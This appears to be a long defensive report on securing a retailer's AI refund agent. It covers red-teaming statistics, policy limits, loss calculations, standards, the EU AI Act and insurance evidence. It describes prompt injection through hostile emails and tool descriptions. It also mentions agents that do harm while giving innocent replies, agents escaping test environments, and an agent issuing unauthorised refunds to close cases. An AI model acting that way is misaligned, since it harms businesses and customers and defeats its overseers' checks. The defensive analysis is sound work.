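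However, a thief can keep trying. If each of 300 hostile emails has an independent 0.5% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 78%. The thief could then send the successful email again. When Dziemian and colleagues reran a sample of successful attacks on the same models, at least half worked a second time against the Claude and GPT models. The retailer's planning assumption that a tenth of hostile emails work is a reasonable middle figure between the success rate of a thief's first guesses and that of an email that has already worked.

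More capable models were not reliably safer. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak and statistically insignificant link between a model's score on a hard science test and its resistance to attack. NIST's AI centre, CAISI, helped with the analysis and suggests in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that buyers use such results to compare models. The few attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, while attacks that beat the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. A retailer with a robust model is therefore fairly safe from attacks that criminals developed on a weak one.

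The 13 models are all from 2025 or earlier, and at least some later models do better. Of a saved set of previously successful attacks, 16% worked against Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan had repeated the competition several times by August 2026.

Still, agents remain vulnerable. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark from October, an AI judge counted an average of 19.6% of attacked runs as compromised, while a simpler automatic check counted 15.4%. The attacks and tasks differ from Gray Swan's, so the higher rates don't mean that models have got worse. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier, larger competition in which 1.8 million attacks on 22 models produced more than 60,000 successes, again a little over 3%.

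### Google's three principles

Google designs its defences on the assumption that some attacks will succeed. Díaz and colleagues propose that agents have human controllers, limited powers and observable actions. SAIF's agent controls, which the retailer has already applied to refunds, put these principles into practice.

Human control means that known people are in charge of each agent, and that the system can distinguish their instructions from everything else it reads. A person should also confirm any critical or irreversible action. The principle is awkward to apply at the retailer, where employees are in charge of the agent but customers use it. When a customer writes "Please refund my order", the agent has to respond to the instruction without simply obeying it. The developers can have the model treat each email as a claim and pass it to the refund tool, which determines whether to pay.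 Telling the model to ignore instructions in emails would make it useless.

The principle of limited powers goes further than ordinary least privilege because Díaz and colleagues want an agent's permissions to change with the task. An agent answering a question about a late parcel does not need the refund tool, so the retailer could switch it off for that conversation. That would prevent a memo hidden in a delivery query from triggering a refund, though an attacker could get around this by writing a refund claim instead. Díaz and colleagues also want to prevent agents from widening their own permissions and to let users inspect and withdraw any authority they have given.

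For observability, developers log what the agent read, which tools it used and with what inputs, what it produced and, ideally, its intermediate reasoning. They also label each action as one that only reads information, such as searching for an order, or one that changes something, such as issuing a refund. Sending a reply is easy to overlook, but it can disclose a customer's address to someone outside the company. The log should come from the tools because the agent's own account of its actions is poor evidence. Participants in Gray Swan's competition often got an agent to do harm and then produce an innocent-looking reply.

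### Fixed rules and model-based defences

Díaz and colleagues combine ordinary software with defences that use AI. The ordinary software, which Google calls a policy engine, runs outside the model and intercepts each action before it happens. It can allow the action, block it or require a person to confirm it. In their example, the engine requires confirmation for purchases between $100 and $500 and blocks anything larger.

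The model-based defences include training the main model on examples of attacks, using smaller models to screen its inputs and outputs, and having a model predict whether a plan will end badly. They recognise many attacks that no programmer anticipated, but they miss some, and nobody can predict which.

A policy engine applies the same rule every time, so engineers can test it thoroughly, and no wording in an email can change it. However, it handles context poorly. Suppose the retailer blocked refunds whenever the agent had opened an attachment from a stranger. The rule would block refunds prompted by an attacker's document, but it would also block refunds for every customer who sent a photograph of a broken vase. A model could usually tell the two apart, but an attacker could keep trying until it made a mistake.

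The retailer should therefore use models to reduce the number of bad requests and fixed rules to limit the damage from those that remain. Díaz and colleagues also recommend rerunning old attacks, and trying variations of them, after each change. These tests would show the retailer whether a new version of the vendor's model had brought back an old weakness.

### How the limits bound the loss

The manager can calculate how much each rule reduces the expected loss. The retailer has been planning for ten hostile emails a day, of which a tenth get past the filter and persuade the agent. On a bad day, a determined attacker might send 1,000. Suppose attackers request a $900 refund for a camera if nothing stops them, and otherwise request the largest refund that doesn't need an employee's approval. The expected loss for the day is the number of hostile emails, times the share that work, times the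 size of each refund, up to any daily limit.

| Controls in force | 10 hostile emails, 10% work | 1,000 hostile emails, 10% work | 1,000 hostile emails, 1% work |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $900 | $90,000 | $9,000 |
| Cap of $200 per refund | $200 | $20,000 | $2,000 |
| Cap, and approval above $50 | $50 | $5,000 | $500 |
| Cap, approval, and $1,000 daily limit on automatic refunds | $50 | $1,000 | $500 |

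The cap and the approval rule make each false refund smaller, but the total still grows with the number of emails. Only the daily limit stops that growth, and it also makes the filter less important. On the bad day, a filter ten times better would save $81,000 if the retailer had no limits, but only $500 if it had all of them.

The table assumes that attackers avoid the employee. They could instead ask for $200 and hope for approval. On the bad day, 100 such requests would reach the employee. If the employee wrongly approved 5% of them, the retailer would lose $1,000, as much as the whole automatic limit. If the employee was tired and approved 20%, the retailer would lose $4,000.

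The finance director's worst case of $30,000 a month covered only automatic refunds, so it left out this possibility. The retailer can add another limit, say $2,000 a day in approved refunds, after which a manager has to find out why there are so many. It can then lose at most $3,000 a day to the agent's refunds, however badly the filter and the model perform.

Over a 30-day month, that would still come to $90,000, so the retailer also needs to notice the attack. If someone reads the refund log every morning, an attack that starts just after the check can use up that day's limits and, after midnight, the next day's. The retailer would lose at most $6,000 before that person switched off the refund tool.

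These ceilings hold only if the refund tool enforces the limits in code that the agent can't change, and if the agent has no other way to give away money, such as by issuing discount codes or replacement goods. Leaked addresses have no comparable ceiling, because even one leak may be unacceptable. To prevent leaks, the retailer has to rely on keeping addresses out of the agent's reach.

### What the limits cost in usefulness

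Díaz and colleagues describe the trade-off between safety and usefulness but don't measure it, so the retailer has to measure it from its own records. Suppose it receives 60 honest refund claims a day. Forty are for $50 or less and average $20, fifteen are between $50 and $200, and five are larger.

Under the $200 cap, employees handle the five largest claims. The approval rule makes another 15 customers wait. If each approval takes three minutes, the rule uses 45 minutes of an employee's time a day, which costs $18 at $24 an hour. It reduces the expected loss on an ordinary day from $200 to $50, so it easily pays for itself. If the filter were ten times better, the rule would save only $15, slightly less than the wages, and would be worth keeping mainly as insurance against a bad day.

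The daily limit delays nobody on an ordinary day because the small refunds total $800. If claims doubled after a holiday, small refunds would total $1,600, and about 30 of the 80 customers with small claims would have to wait. Lowering the limit to $200, the stricter option the finance director considered, would make about 30 of the usual 40 customers wait every day.

The retailer could also require approval for every refund the agent recommends. That would take nearly three hours a day and leave the agent as little more than a drafting tool.

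A limit per customer would inconvenience fewer honest people. If each account could receive only one automatic refund a month, most honest customers would never notice, but a thief would need 20 accounts to take $1,000 in a month at $50 a time. This limit depends on the sign-in link from the earlier design.

### CoSAI's principles for agents

CoSAI published its principles in July 2025, two months after Google's paper. The summary in OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Marks First Anniversary with New Principles* (2025) matches Google's three principles fairly closely.

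| Google's principle | CoSAI's principle | What CoSAI adds |
|---|---|---|
| Human controllers | Human-governed and accountable | Controls that reflect the level of risk and the expected business results |
| Limited powers | Bounded and resilient | Continuous validation and predictable ways of failing |
| Observable actions | Transparent and verifiable | A secure supply chain for the AI components |

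Google has a role in CoSAI, so the similarity does not independently confirm that Google's principles are right. But CoSAI's additions are useful. For example, the refund tool checks claims against the courier's records, which will sometimes be unavailable. If the tool then relies on the agent's account, an attacker only has to wait for an outage. To fail predictably, the tool could stop automatic refunds and pass the claims to an employee.

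### Tools, identity and responsibility

In 2026, CoSAI moved from principles to specific problems. It says it published guidance on the Model Context Protocol in January, agent identity and access in April, and shared responsibility in May.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common way to connect models to tools without building a separate connection for each tool. A courier might offer an MCP server that any shop's agent can use to look up parcels. The server describes each tool, and the model reads the description to work out when and how to use it. The courier, or anyone who breaks into its server, can therefore write text that the shop's model will read.

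Díaz and colleagues warn about deceptive tool descriptions, particularly when an agent adds other companies' tools while running. The retailer should add the courier to its diagram of who can write to each part of the system, and have a developer approve any change to a tool description before the agent sees it. CoSAI is preparing a second version of its MCP guidance, so teams using the January version should expect to revise their work.

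An agent's identity matters most when something has gone wrong. If the agent logs in with an employee's account, the records will show the employee paying the false refunds, and nobody can block the agent without also blocking the employee. The agent needs its own account, with credentials that expire quickly and work only for the tools it uses. Each refund record should name both the agent and the customer it was acting for. Tracing a request to a customer becomes harder when agents pass work to one another, because the last agent in the chain has to establish who made the original request. CoSAI titled a podcast on agent identity "The Agentic Identity Problem No One Has Solved Yet".

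Shared responsibility is about who has to prevent a failure and who has to deal with it afterwards. The vendor could have helped to stop a false refund by training the model to resist injection better, the courier by securing its server, and the retailer by setting a lower limit. Google's table of risks makes the retailer alone responsible for rogue actions, so a framework that divides the work among several parties should be a better basis for negotiating with the vendor. But the framework isn't a contract, and the vendor owes the retailer only what the two have agreed.

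CoSAI has also brought OWASP, the Cloud Security Alliance and the AI Alliance onto its technical steering committee, which may eventually reduce the overlap between the industry's lists.

### NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative

NIST began its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to support industry-led standards and open protocols for agents. In a summary for clients, the law firm Pillsbury expected the initiative to cover security controls, identity and authorisation, testing, and ways for agents from different companies to work together. All four would help the retailer, especially if a standard let it change vendors without rebuilding the controls around the agent.

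The early work consisted mostly of asking questions. NIST requested comments by 9 March on threats to agents, human oversight, secure development and monitoring. It also planned April listening sessions on obstacles to adopting AI in finance, health care and education, but not in retail.

In a related but more concrete project, NIST's cybersecurity centre issued a concept paper on how software and AI agents should prove who they are and receive permissions, with comments due by 2 April. Pillsbury reports that the project may lead to a demonstration that applies existing identity standards to agents. Using existing standards would suit the retailer, which could extend its current system for managing employees' accounts to the agent. NIST was still developing its ideas on 27 October, when it published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second post in a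 series on the subject.

None of this binds the retailer. Pillsbury, a law firm that offers to help prepare comments, advises companies to comment early, before the results influence regulators and purchasing requirements. The firm has an interest in giving this advice, and a small retailer would probably gain more by spending the time on its refund tool.

### Ten practices for incidents

NIST, NSA and CISA issued ten incident practices in October 2026, after a summer in which agents from several leading developers escaped from test environments and broke into real organisations. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls the practices the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing test environments. The agencies group the practices into five stages. The last column suggests what a retailer could do at each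 stage.

| Stage | Practices | Version for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Technical controls; readiness of the organisation and staff | Set the refund limits and rehearse switching off the tool |
| Detect | Monitoring for unexpected activity; checking and securing the monitors | Send an alert when refunds rise sharply, and test that the alert works |
| Respond | Collecting evidence; shutting down unwanted activity | Save the emails and logs, then disable the refund tool |
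| Recover | Strengthening containment before restarting | Run the saved emails against the repaired system |
| Report | Coordinating with those affected; notifying government; sharing information publicly | Tell affected customers and the vendor |

NIST, NSA and CISA wrote mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but said the practices may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. Some of the advice, such as watching for ways an agent could copy a model's weights, is clearly for laboratories, but much of the rest works for a shop. The agencies recommend restricting an agent's network access to an approved list where possible, building a way to stop the agent quickly, and giving outsiders a way to report problems. A customer who receives somebody else's order details should be able to reach a person who can act on the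 problem, not just the agent that sent them.

The agencies' main term, "SI control incident", doesn't cover the injected email, but it could cover an agent refunding every complaint to close cases faster, if the refunds were significant and broke the retailer's policy. The agencies also define near-misses as events that could easily have become incidents but didn't. If the agent tried to pay $900 without being instructed to and the refund tool blocked it, that would probably count as a near-miss. The retailer should log blocked attempts, because a sudden run of them gives early warning without paying out any money.

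The agencies use the term "control incident" inconsistently across their publications. In its announcement, NSA (2026) describes control incidents as significant actions with real effects "outside of the user's intent". An injected refund would fit that description, although the guidance excludes it. NSA also urges every organisation that uses AI to adopt the practices, while the guidance addresses a much narrower audience. NIST's November report on incident management was broader, covering attacks on AI systems as well as misuse and malfunction.

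CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework* (2026) would help the retailer more with the injected email. Its sample playbooks, which are prepared steps for responders, include one for detecting prompt injection through several channels. The retailer can combine that playbook with the government's advice on shutting down and restarting, which applies whatever caused the false refunds.

Johnson reports that the agencies caution against relying only on other AI systems to monitor an agent. The president of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told Congress in October that leading developers do almost exactly that, because they have too much data for people to read. The retailer has only a few dozen refunds a day, so an employee can read every entry in the log.

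The agencies also want executives to hear about the risks and then take part in decisions to pause or restart a project. At the retailer, that could mean the refund tool stays off until the finance director approves restarting it. Otherwise, a support manager with a growing queue of unhappy customers might restart it before anyone has found the cause of the problem.

Finally, the agencies recommend working with independent external auditors and evaluators. Johnson notes that critics think Anthropic and OpenAI depend too heavily on a few little-known research organisations for this work, and ask why the companies don't use established security firms. The retailer's needs are simpler, since a competent security firm can send the agent hostile emails for a few days and check whether the refund tool ever pays more than its limits allow.

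## Showing others that the controls are in place

A security firm that has spent a few days attacking the refund agent knows whether the refund tool keeps to its limits, but a customer, insurer or regulator has to rely on what the retailer shows them. The table lists the kinds of evidence they can ask for, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Form of assurance | Evidence | Who examines it | How often | What can pass unnoticed |
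|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | The company's own answers | Only the company | Whenever it likes | Optimistic answers, controls that exist only on paper |
| Supplier questionnaire | Written answers, perhaps with policies attached | The customer's staff | Before a contract and at renewal | Anything the customer didn't ask about |
| Certification | Policies, interviews and a sample of records | An accredited auditor | Usually a full audit every three years and a shorter one each year | A weak system that the company manages in an orderly way |
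| Independent testing | The running system's response to attacks | Outside specialists | Before launch and, ideally, after major changes | Attacks nobody tried, and anything that changed afterwards |
| Regulatory assessment | Whatever the authority demands, including internal records | A public authority | Rarely, and often after a complaint | Most systems, because the authority never looks at them |

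The ranking reflects how hard it would be for a company to mislead the examiner, so it isn't strict. A regulator can demand documents that a tester would never see, but might never test the agent with a hostile email. A questionnaire can also be more useful than a certificate if the customer asks good questions. A company can simply answer yes to "Do you have controls against prompt injection?", but to answer "What is the largest refund the agent can issue without an employee, and where is that limit enforced?" it has to give a number and say where to check it.

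A questionnaire also carries more weight than a self-assessment such as Google's because its answers can become part of a contract, and the supplier can then be sued over a false one.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to run its AI. IEC (2023), one of its two publishers, says it is for organisations that provide AI products and for those that only use them, so the vendor and the retailer could both get a certificate.

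The standard follows a cycle called Plan-Do-Check-Act. The retailer would assess the risk of false refunds and choose controls, put them in place, check whether they work, and correct what doesn't. The auditor reads the policies, interviews employees and looks at a sample of records to see whether the retailer follows this cycle in practice.

An auditor can do all of that without attacking the agent. Danish Standards' *ISO/IEC 42001* describes the standard as a way to manage AI across an organisation "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications". Suppose the retailer's tests show that 30% of injected emails produce a refund. The retailer records the result and schedules a review for the spring, and its finance director accepts the risk in writing. An auditor could find all of this in order, but would fail a competitor with a much safer agent and no written risk assessment.

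Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, makes the same objection and proposes a licence for each deployment instead. Regulators would score a system on risk, alignment, effects on third parties, control and auditability, and could withdraw the licence later. This would be closer to what a customer wants to know, but a badly defined score can be as uninformative as a policy. Saparning's rule approves a system only if all five scores are high enough, yet it defines the risk score as the probability and severity of harm. Taken literally, the rule makes it easier for a dangerous system to pass, though Saparning presumably intended the reverse.

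The certificate still has some value, because a company that has named an owner for each AI system and reviews its failures will probably notice a problem, such as a bad week of refunds, sooner than one that hasn't. This doesn't show that certified companies have fewer incidents, and most of the evidence on that question comes from ordinary cybersecurity.

Customers should also check the certificate's scope. A vendor might have certified the department that makes its image tools but not the one that trains the model the retailer rents. European standards bodies adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard in 2026, according to a catalogue entry from the Slovenian institute SIST (2026). That alone doesn't mean a certified company complies with the EU AI Act.

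### STAR for AI

The Cloud Security Alliance designed STAR for AI to add security controls to this kind of certificate. It based the scheme on the AI Controls Matrix and launched it on 23 October 2025 (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025). Companies publish their results in a registry, so the retailer can look up a vendor before talking to its sales staff.

At Level 1, a company fills in a questionnaire about how it implements the Matrix's controls, and no outside auditor checks the answers. The company can word its answers more carefully and earn an extra badge through Valid-AI-ted, a service that, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, uses AI to evaluate the completed questionnaire against benchmarks such as completeness. The service might catch a vague or missing answer, but it can't detect a false answer that is clear and complete, because it evaluates only the company's description of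 its system.

Level 2 involves an outside auditor. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI*, a company can build on ISO/IEC 42001, on the older information-security standard ISO/IEC 27001, or on SOC 2, an accountant's report on a service company's controls.

The meaning of Level 2 has changed since its launch. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2* (2025) required an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a completed questionnaire and a Valid-AI-ted score. An auditor had examined the management system, but the company supplied its own answers about particular security controls. The Alliance now describes the extra controls on the ISO/IEC 42001 route as "implemented and assessed", and its *Submission Guide* requires the certification auditor to make the submission. A customer should therefore check the date and route of a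 listing as well as its level.

At launch, companies could also answer "YES" for a control with minor gaps if they documented the gaps and set a date for fixing them. This is sensible, because demanding perfection would encourage false answers. But each company decides which gaps are minor. If the retailer had capped refunds but not yet discount codes, it might call that a minor gap, even though a thief would then ask for discount codes instead.

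### What an outside test can prove

Independent testing is the only common form of assurance in which somebody tries to make the agent fail, but its results are easy to misread. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, three researchers at Infosys, warn in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) that an attack success rate describes only one session and that an auditor may not be able to reproduce it. They suggest averaging several runs. The rate also depends on whether the attacks suit the application, so a tester who asks the refund agent how to make explosives will learn little about how it handles refunds.

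Suppose a security firm sends 300 hostile emails and none produces a refund. If every email had the same independent chance of working, the retailer could be 95% confident that this chance was below about 1% (roughly three divided by the number of attempts). At a 1% rate, 1,000 hostile emails in a day would produce about ten false refunds. Showing that the rate was below 0.1% would take about 3,000 failed attempts in a row. The calculation applies only to emails like the ones the firm sent, and a thief has good reason to write different ones.

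The refund tool is ordinary code, so it is much easier to test. The testers can ask it for $50.01 without approval, or for a twenty-first automatic refund of $50 on the same day. They should also send two requests at the same time, because a badly written tool may check the daily total for both before it records either. An outsider would learn more about the retailer's maximum loss from running a few dozen tests like these and reading the code than from thousands of emails.

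A useful test report gives the model version, the date, the number of attempts, the filters in use and the definition of success. The customer should also ask how many tests the retailer has commissioned. Saparning notes that companies often pay for their own audits, and a company that pays for three tests can choose to show only the best.

### The UK code and the European standard

The UK government published its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* on 31 January 2025 as a voluntary code and as the draft for an international standard. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards institute, turned it into a technical specification that April and adopted it as a European standard, EN 304 223, on 8 December. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. Companies don't have to follow the standard unless a contract or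 law requires it.

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) cites SAIF and has 13 principles, which range from staff training to the disposal of old models. It divides duties among several roles. The UK government classes organisations that only use third-party AI components as "System Operators", which fits the retailer. But ETSI defines developers to include anyone who creates or adapts an AI system, and the retailer wrote the agent's instructions and built its refund tool, so it would be safer for the retailer to read the developers' duties as well.

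EN 304 223 uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. System operators must test before deployment, but the standard only recommends that they use independent testers. They must log what the system and its users do, but the standard only recommends that they analyse the logs. The retailer could therefore record every refund, never open the log, and still meet the logging requirement. Other requirements are more demanding. The retailer would need an inventory of its AI assets, a tested plan for incidents, a public way to report vulnerabilities, and an assessment of its vendor.

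ETSI refers readers to a companion document, TS 104 216, for guidance on evaluating a system against EN 304 223. A supplier that claims to meet the standard should be able to name the assessor, which will often be the supplier itself, and explain the method.

ETSI (2026) also questioned point-in-time audits when it launched a separate specification, TS 104 008. It called them "no longer sufficient" for AI systems that keep changing, and proposed automated, continuing assessment. The retailer could do a small version of this by sending fifty saved attacks to a copy of the agent every night. The copy would need a dummy refund tool so that the test doesn't issue real refunds.

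### Security duties in the EU AI Act

The binding security duties in Article 15 of the EU AI Act apply only to systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or identify people from biometric data. The refund agent is almost certainly not high-risk, but if the retailer used the same model to rank job applications, that system would be high-risk.

Under the European Commission's *Article 15*, high-risk systems must have an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle, which the article does not quantify. They must also resist attempts by outsiders to change their behavior by exploiting vulnerabilities. Providers must take measures, where appropriate, against threats such as data poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. The article doesn't list prompt injection, but the general duty seems broad enough to cover it. In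 *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte et al. find shortcomings in Articles 15 and 55 and hope that technical standards and benchmarks will address them.

Those standards are late, which is one reason legislators gave for changing the timetable. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main high-risk duties, which had been due in August 2026 for uses such as screening job applicants and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The table gives the dates that now apply.

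| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Article 55, for the most capable general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Fines on providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2027 | Article 15, for high-risk uses such as screening job applicants |
| 2 August 2028 | Article 15, for high-risk AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

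A high-risk system put on the market before the requirements start to apply to it is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. This exemption does not extend to systems for public authorities. A company could launch a hiring tool in November 2027, leave the design alone, and stay outside Article 15 for years. This gives companies a reason not to change old systems, while security people would normally want to encourage changes because old systems need them most.

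Regulatory assessment also involves the regulator less than its name suggests, because providers of most high-risk systems outside regulated products assess their own conformity. Of these systems, the 2026 regulation's list of categories for outside assessment bodies includes only biometric ones. Authorities can step in later. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the European Commission's AI Office now has clearer inspection powers and sole supervision of AI systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model. A retailer that builds its own system on a rented model would normally deal with a national authority instead. The AI Office's slides for a webinar run by ENISA (2025), the EU's cybersecurity agency, treat a high-risk system that isn't secure against cyberattacks as unsafe by definition, so a security failure could become a product-safety case.

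Article 55 applies to vendors of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, they must run and document adversarial tests, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and its physical infrastructure. These duties have applied since August 2025, but the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* delays fines for another year.

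Providers can use a code of practice to show that they comply. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the code covers insider threats and protection against theft throughout the model's life. A vendor that follows the code has probably made its weights harder to steal. The retailer learns very little from this about whether the model will treat a fake memo in an email as real, because the required adversarial tests are for risks much larger than a $200 refund.

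### How voluntary frameworks acquire force

Contracts are the quickest way to make a voluntary framework binding. Under EN 304 223, a company that chooses an outside provider shall assess that provider and should ensure that it follows the same standard. One large buyer can therefore require its suppliers to follow the standard, and they can require the same of their own suppliers. A recommendation such as "should use independent testers" becomes an obligation for the supplier once it is a clause in a signed contract.

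A company that misdescribes its controls to an insurer can lose its coverage. In 2022, the insurer Travelers asked a court in Illinois to cancel a cyber policy, alleging that the policyholder, an electronics manufacturer, had overstated its use of multi-factor authentication (asking for a second proof of identity besides the password). The two sides agreed to cancel the policy. The retailer would be making a false statement if it told an insurer that "employees approve refunds", because its agent pays refunds of up to $50 by itself.

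Some American states have gone further and written frameworks into legal defences. The best-known example for AI is the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026. Its defence covers only companies that discover their own violations, though people often describe it as protecting any company that follows NIST's AI RMF. A company can discover the violation through an internal review if it substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework. It can also rely on adversarial testing or user feedback, neither of which requires a framework.

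The Texas defence would hardly help with the refund agent anyway, because being tricked into paying for a parcel doesn't violate the Act. The Act mostly prohibits intentional misuse, such as developing AI to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully, and only the state's attorney general can enforce it. For companies that do need the defence, NIST can change what they have to do by revising a document it calls voluntary, because the defence refers to the "latest version".

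Colorado's 2024 AI law included a defence for companies that find and cure a violation while following the AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001, but legislators postponed the law before it took effect. Ohio's 2018 Data Protection Act is more relevant to the retailer's worries about leaked customer data. It gives a company sued over a data breach a defence to certain claims if its written security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework. NIST's CSF and SP 800-53 both qualify, but the AI RMF isn't on the list, so a retailer that followed only the AI RMF might not be able to use the defence.

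Frameworks can gain influence without any statute. KPMG's *Cybersecurity* (2026) suggests that regulators may use NIST's Cyber AI Profile to judge whether a company was diligent. KPMG sells advice on such matters, and the Profile is still a draft, but the prediction is plausible because a regulator investigating a leak needs some idea of what a careful company would have done, and a government document is the obvious place to look.

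### Does this reward security or paperwork?

When following a framework is enough by itself, showing that the controls are in place is mostly paperwork. A company proves that it followed the AI RMF with its own policies, meeting notes and risk assessments. A large company can give this work to a compliance department. The AI Controls Matrix would take the retailer at least 120 hours, enough time for an employee to review 2,400 refunds, or about five months of them at fifteen a day.

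The best argument for legal defences is that without them, a company's lawyers may prefer that it not test its agent too thoroughly, because an opponent can use a record of a serious flaw in court. The Texas law partly removes this problem by letting a company defend itself by showing that it found the violation through testing. This gives companies more reason to look for flaws than a defence for having the right policies, which mainly encourages them to write policies.

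Paperwork can be useful. The record of who accepted the refund limit takes ten minutes to write, and it makes the finance director read the number. Paperwork becomes a problem when the people asking for evidence can't tell a record of a decision from a record of a working control. A buyer could fix much of this by asking for one dated test result for every policy.

### What the retailer can show

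A business customer that has the retailer deliver equipment to its employees' homes would care far more about protecting those addresses than about false refunds. The retailer could show this customer the definition of the order-search tool, which leaves addresses out of the results, and the results of an outside tester's attempts to get one. It could also provide the vendor's certificate, with the scope marked, and a short list of what nobody has tested. Suppliers rarely volunteer such a list, but a customer who finds an untested attachment feature after signing will trust the rest of the evidence less.

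An insurer needs to estimate losses, so the retailer can give it the limits of $1,000 a day in automatic refunds and $2,000 in approved ones, test results showing that the tool enforces both, and the calculation that an attack could cost $6,000 before someone reads the log. The retailer should also provide its log of blocked attempts, the closest thing it has to a record of how often people try. These figures cover only refunds, so the insurer will have to estimate the loss from a leaked address separately, with much less information.

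A regulator would probably get involved after something had gone wrong, perhaps because a customer complained that the agent had revealed her address. It would want records from before the complaint: the risk assessment, the name of whoever accepted the risk, earlier test reports and the agent's logs. A polished summary written the following week would count for little. The retailer would also have to produce the tests its agent failed. Those could help its case if it then fixed the agent and tested it again, but could do a lot of damage if it did nothing. If the retailer deletes refund emails after 90 days and the complaint comes on day 100, it may be unable to show what the agent read.

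The retailer can keep one file for all three, with a date and a model version on every test result. When the vendor replaces the model, the testers have to redo the injected-email tests. The results for the refund limits remain valid until someone changes the tool's code or gives the agent another way to pay.

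## What ordinary cybersecurity shows about checklists and incidents

The retailer's file might satisfy a customer, an insurer and a regulator, but it doesn't show that companies with good files lose less money. To find out whether they do, researchers need to compare many companies with and without a given control, using a record of what later went wrong at each one. Nobody has such a record for AI systems yet, but insurers have one for ordinary IT. Companies have worked through checklists covering passwords, patches and backups for decades. Those that want cyber insurance usually have to tell the insurer which controls they use, and the insurer later learns which of them made a claim.

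Insurance claims are a better measure of harm than most, because a claim usually means that somebody lost money, while an infected laptop may do no harm if the security team cleans it in time. Claims data still leave out uninsured companies and losses too small to report.

### Eighteen studies of controls and losses

The most useful collection of this evidence is *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour, 2024), which reviews academic studies and industry reports. It includes only studies that used data from real systems facing real attackers, examined security controls, and measured an outcome that matters to a whole organisation. A test of whether an antivirus program recognises a particular virus would not meet the last condition. The review also excludes studies from before 2017 because ransomware has changed the threat so much since then.

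Eighteen studies remained, eleven from industry and seven from universities. Woods and Seymour took 128 variables from them, each with a number describing how a control or condition related to incidents. They couldn't average the numbers, because one study might record whether a company "hardens" its systems and another how many network ports it has open. Instead they looked for controls that repeatedly ranked near the top across the studies.

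Reducing the attack surface, the parts of a company's systems that an attacker can reach, came first. This means closing unused ports, switching off risky services and replacing weak default settings. Fast patching came second. The insurer Coalition found that customers running software that its maker no longer supported were 3.69 times as likely to make a claim, and that customers with even one unresolved critical vulnerability were 33% more likely to make one.

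A company's attack surface depends partly on its size. In a study of web-hosting companies, the number of addresses and domains each one managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse of their networks. Dozens of security measurements explained only another 3%. A comparison of companies that ignores size can therefore mostly reflect differences in size.

Woods and Seymour conclude that how a company implements a control matters more than whether it has the control. Both of the leading controls require continual work, so a company can't buy them once and consider them done. They also conclude that laws requiring particular controls are unlikely to reduce risk. They prefer government help with the work, such as the US government's list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to use. Attackers never exploit about 95% of vulnerabilities, so a rule to patch everything within a few days would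 waste a lot of work.

The conclusion about laws goes further than the evidence. The studies mostly compare companies that adopted a control with companies that didn't, which doesn't test what happens when a government requires it. One of the eighteen studies gives some support to a short checklist. Among companies that had six easy controls, including strong passwords, updates and encryption, 42% reported a cyberattack in the past year, compared with 80% of the others. The companies themselves reported both the controls and the attacks, so the true gap could be quite different.

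Two biases affect the ranking. Researchers can scan a company's ports and patches from outside, but they need its cooperation to learn how it manages accounts or reads its logs, so the leading controls rank highly partly because they are easy to see. Most of the industry reports also come from firms that sell insurance or security services. Woods and Seymour find the results reassuring on the second point, because the reports favour tedious work by a company's own staff over products that the firms could sell.

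### What Marsh's scores measure

The most quoted numbers in the review come from the insurance broker Marsh. Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023) matched companies' answers to a security questionnaire with claims from November 2020 to November 2021. It counted both actual claims and warnings to the insurer about possible losses.

For each question, the analysts divided the percentage of companies answering "no" that filed a claim by the same percentage for companies answering "yes". Marsh calls the result signal strength. If 4% of companies without a control filed a claim and 2% of companies with it did, the signal strength would be 2.

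| Control | Signal strength | Companies that had it |
|---|---|---|
| Hardening, with tools that enforce secure settings | 5.58 | 96% |
| Privileged access management, which limits administrator rights on computers | 2.92 | 35% |
| A target of seven days for patching high-severity vulnerabilities | 2.19 | 24% |
| A target of seven days for patching critical vulnerabilities | 1.57 | 53% |

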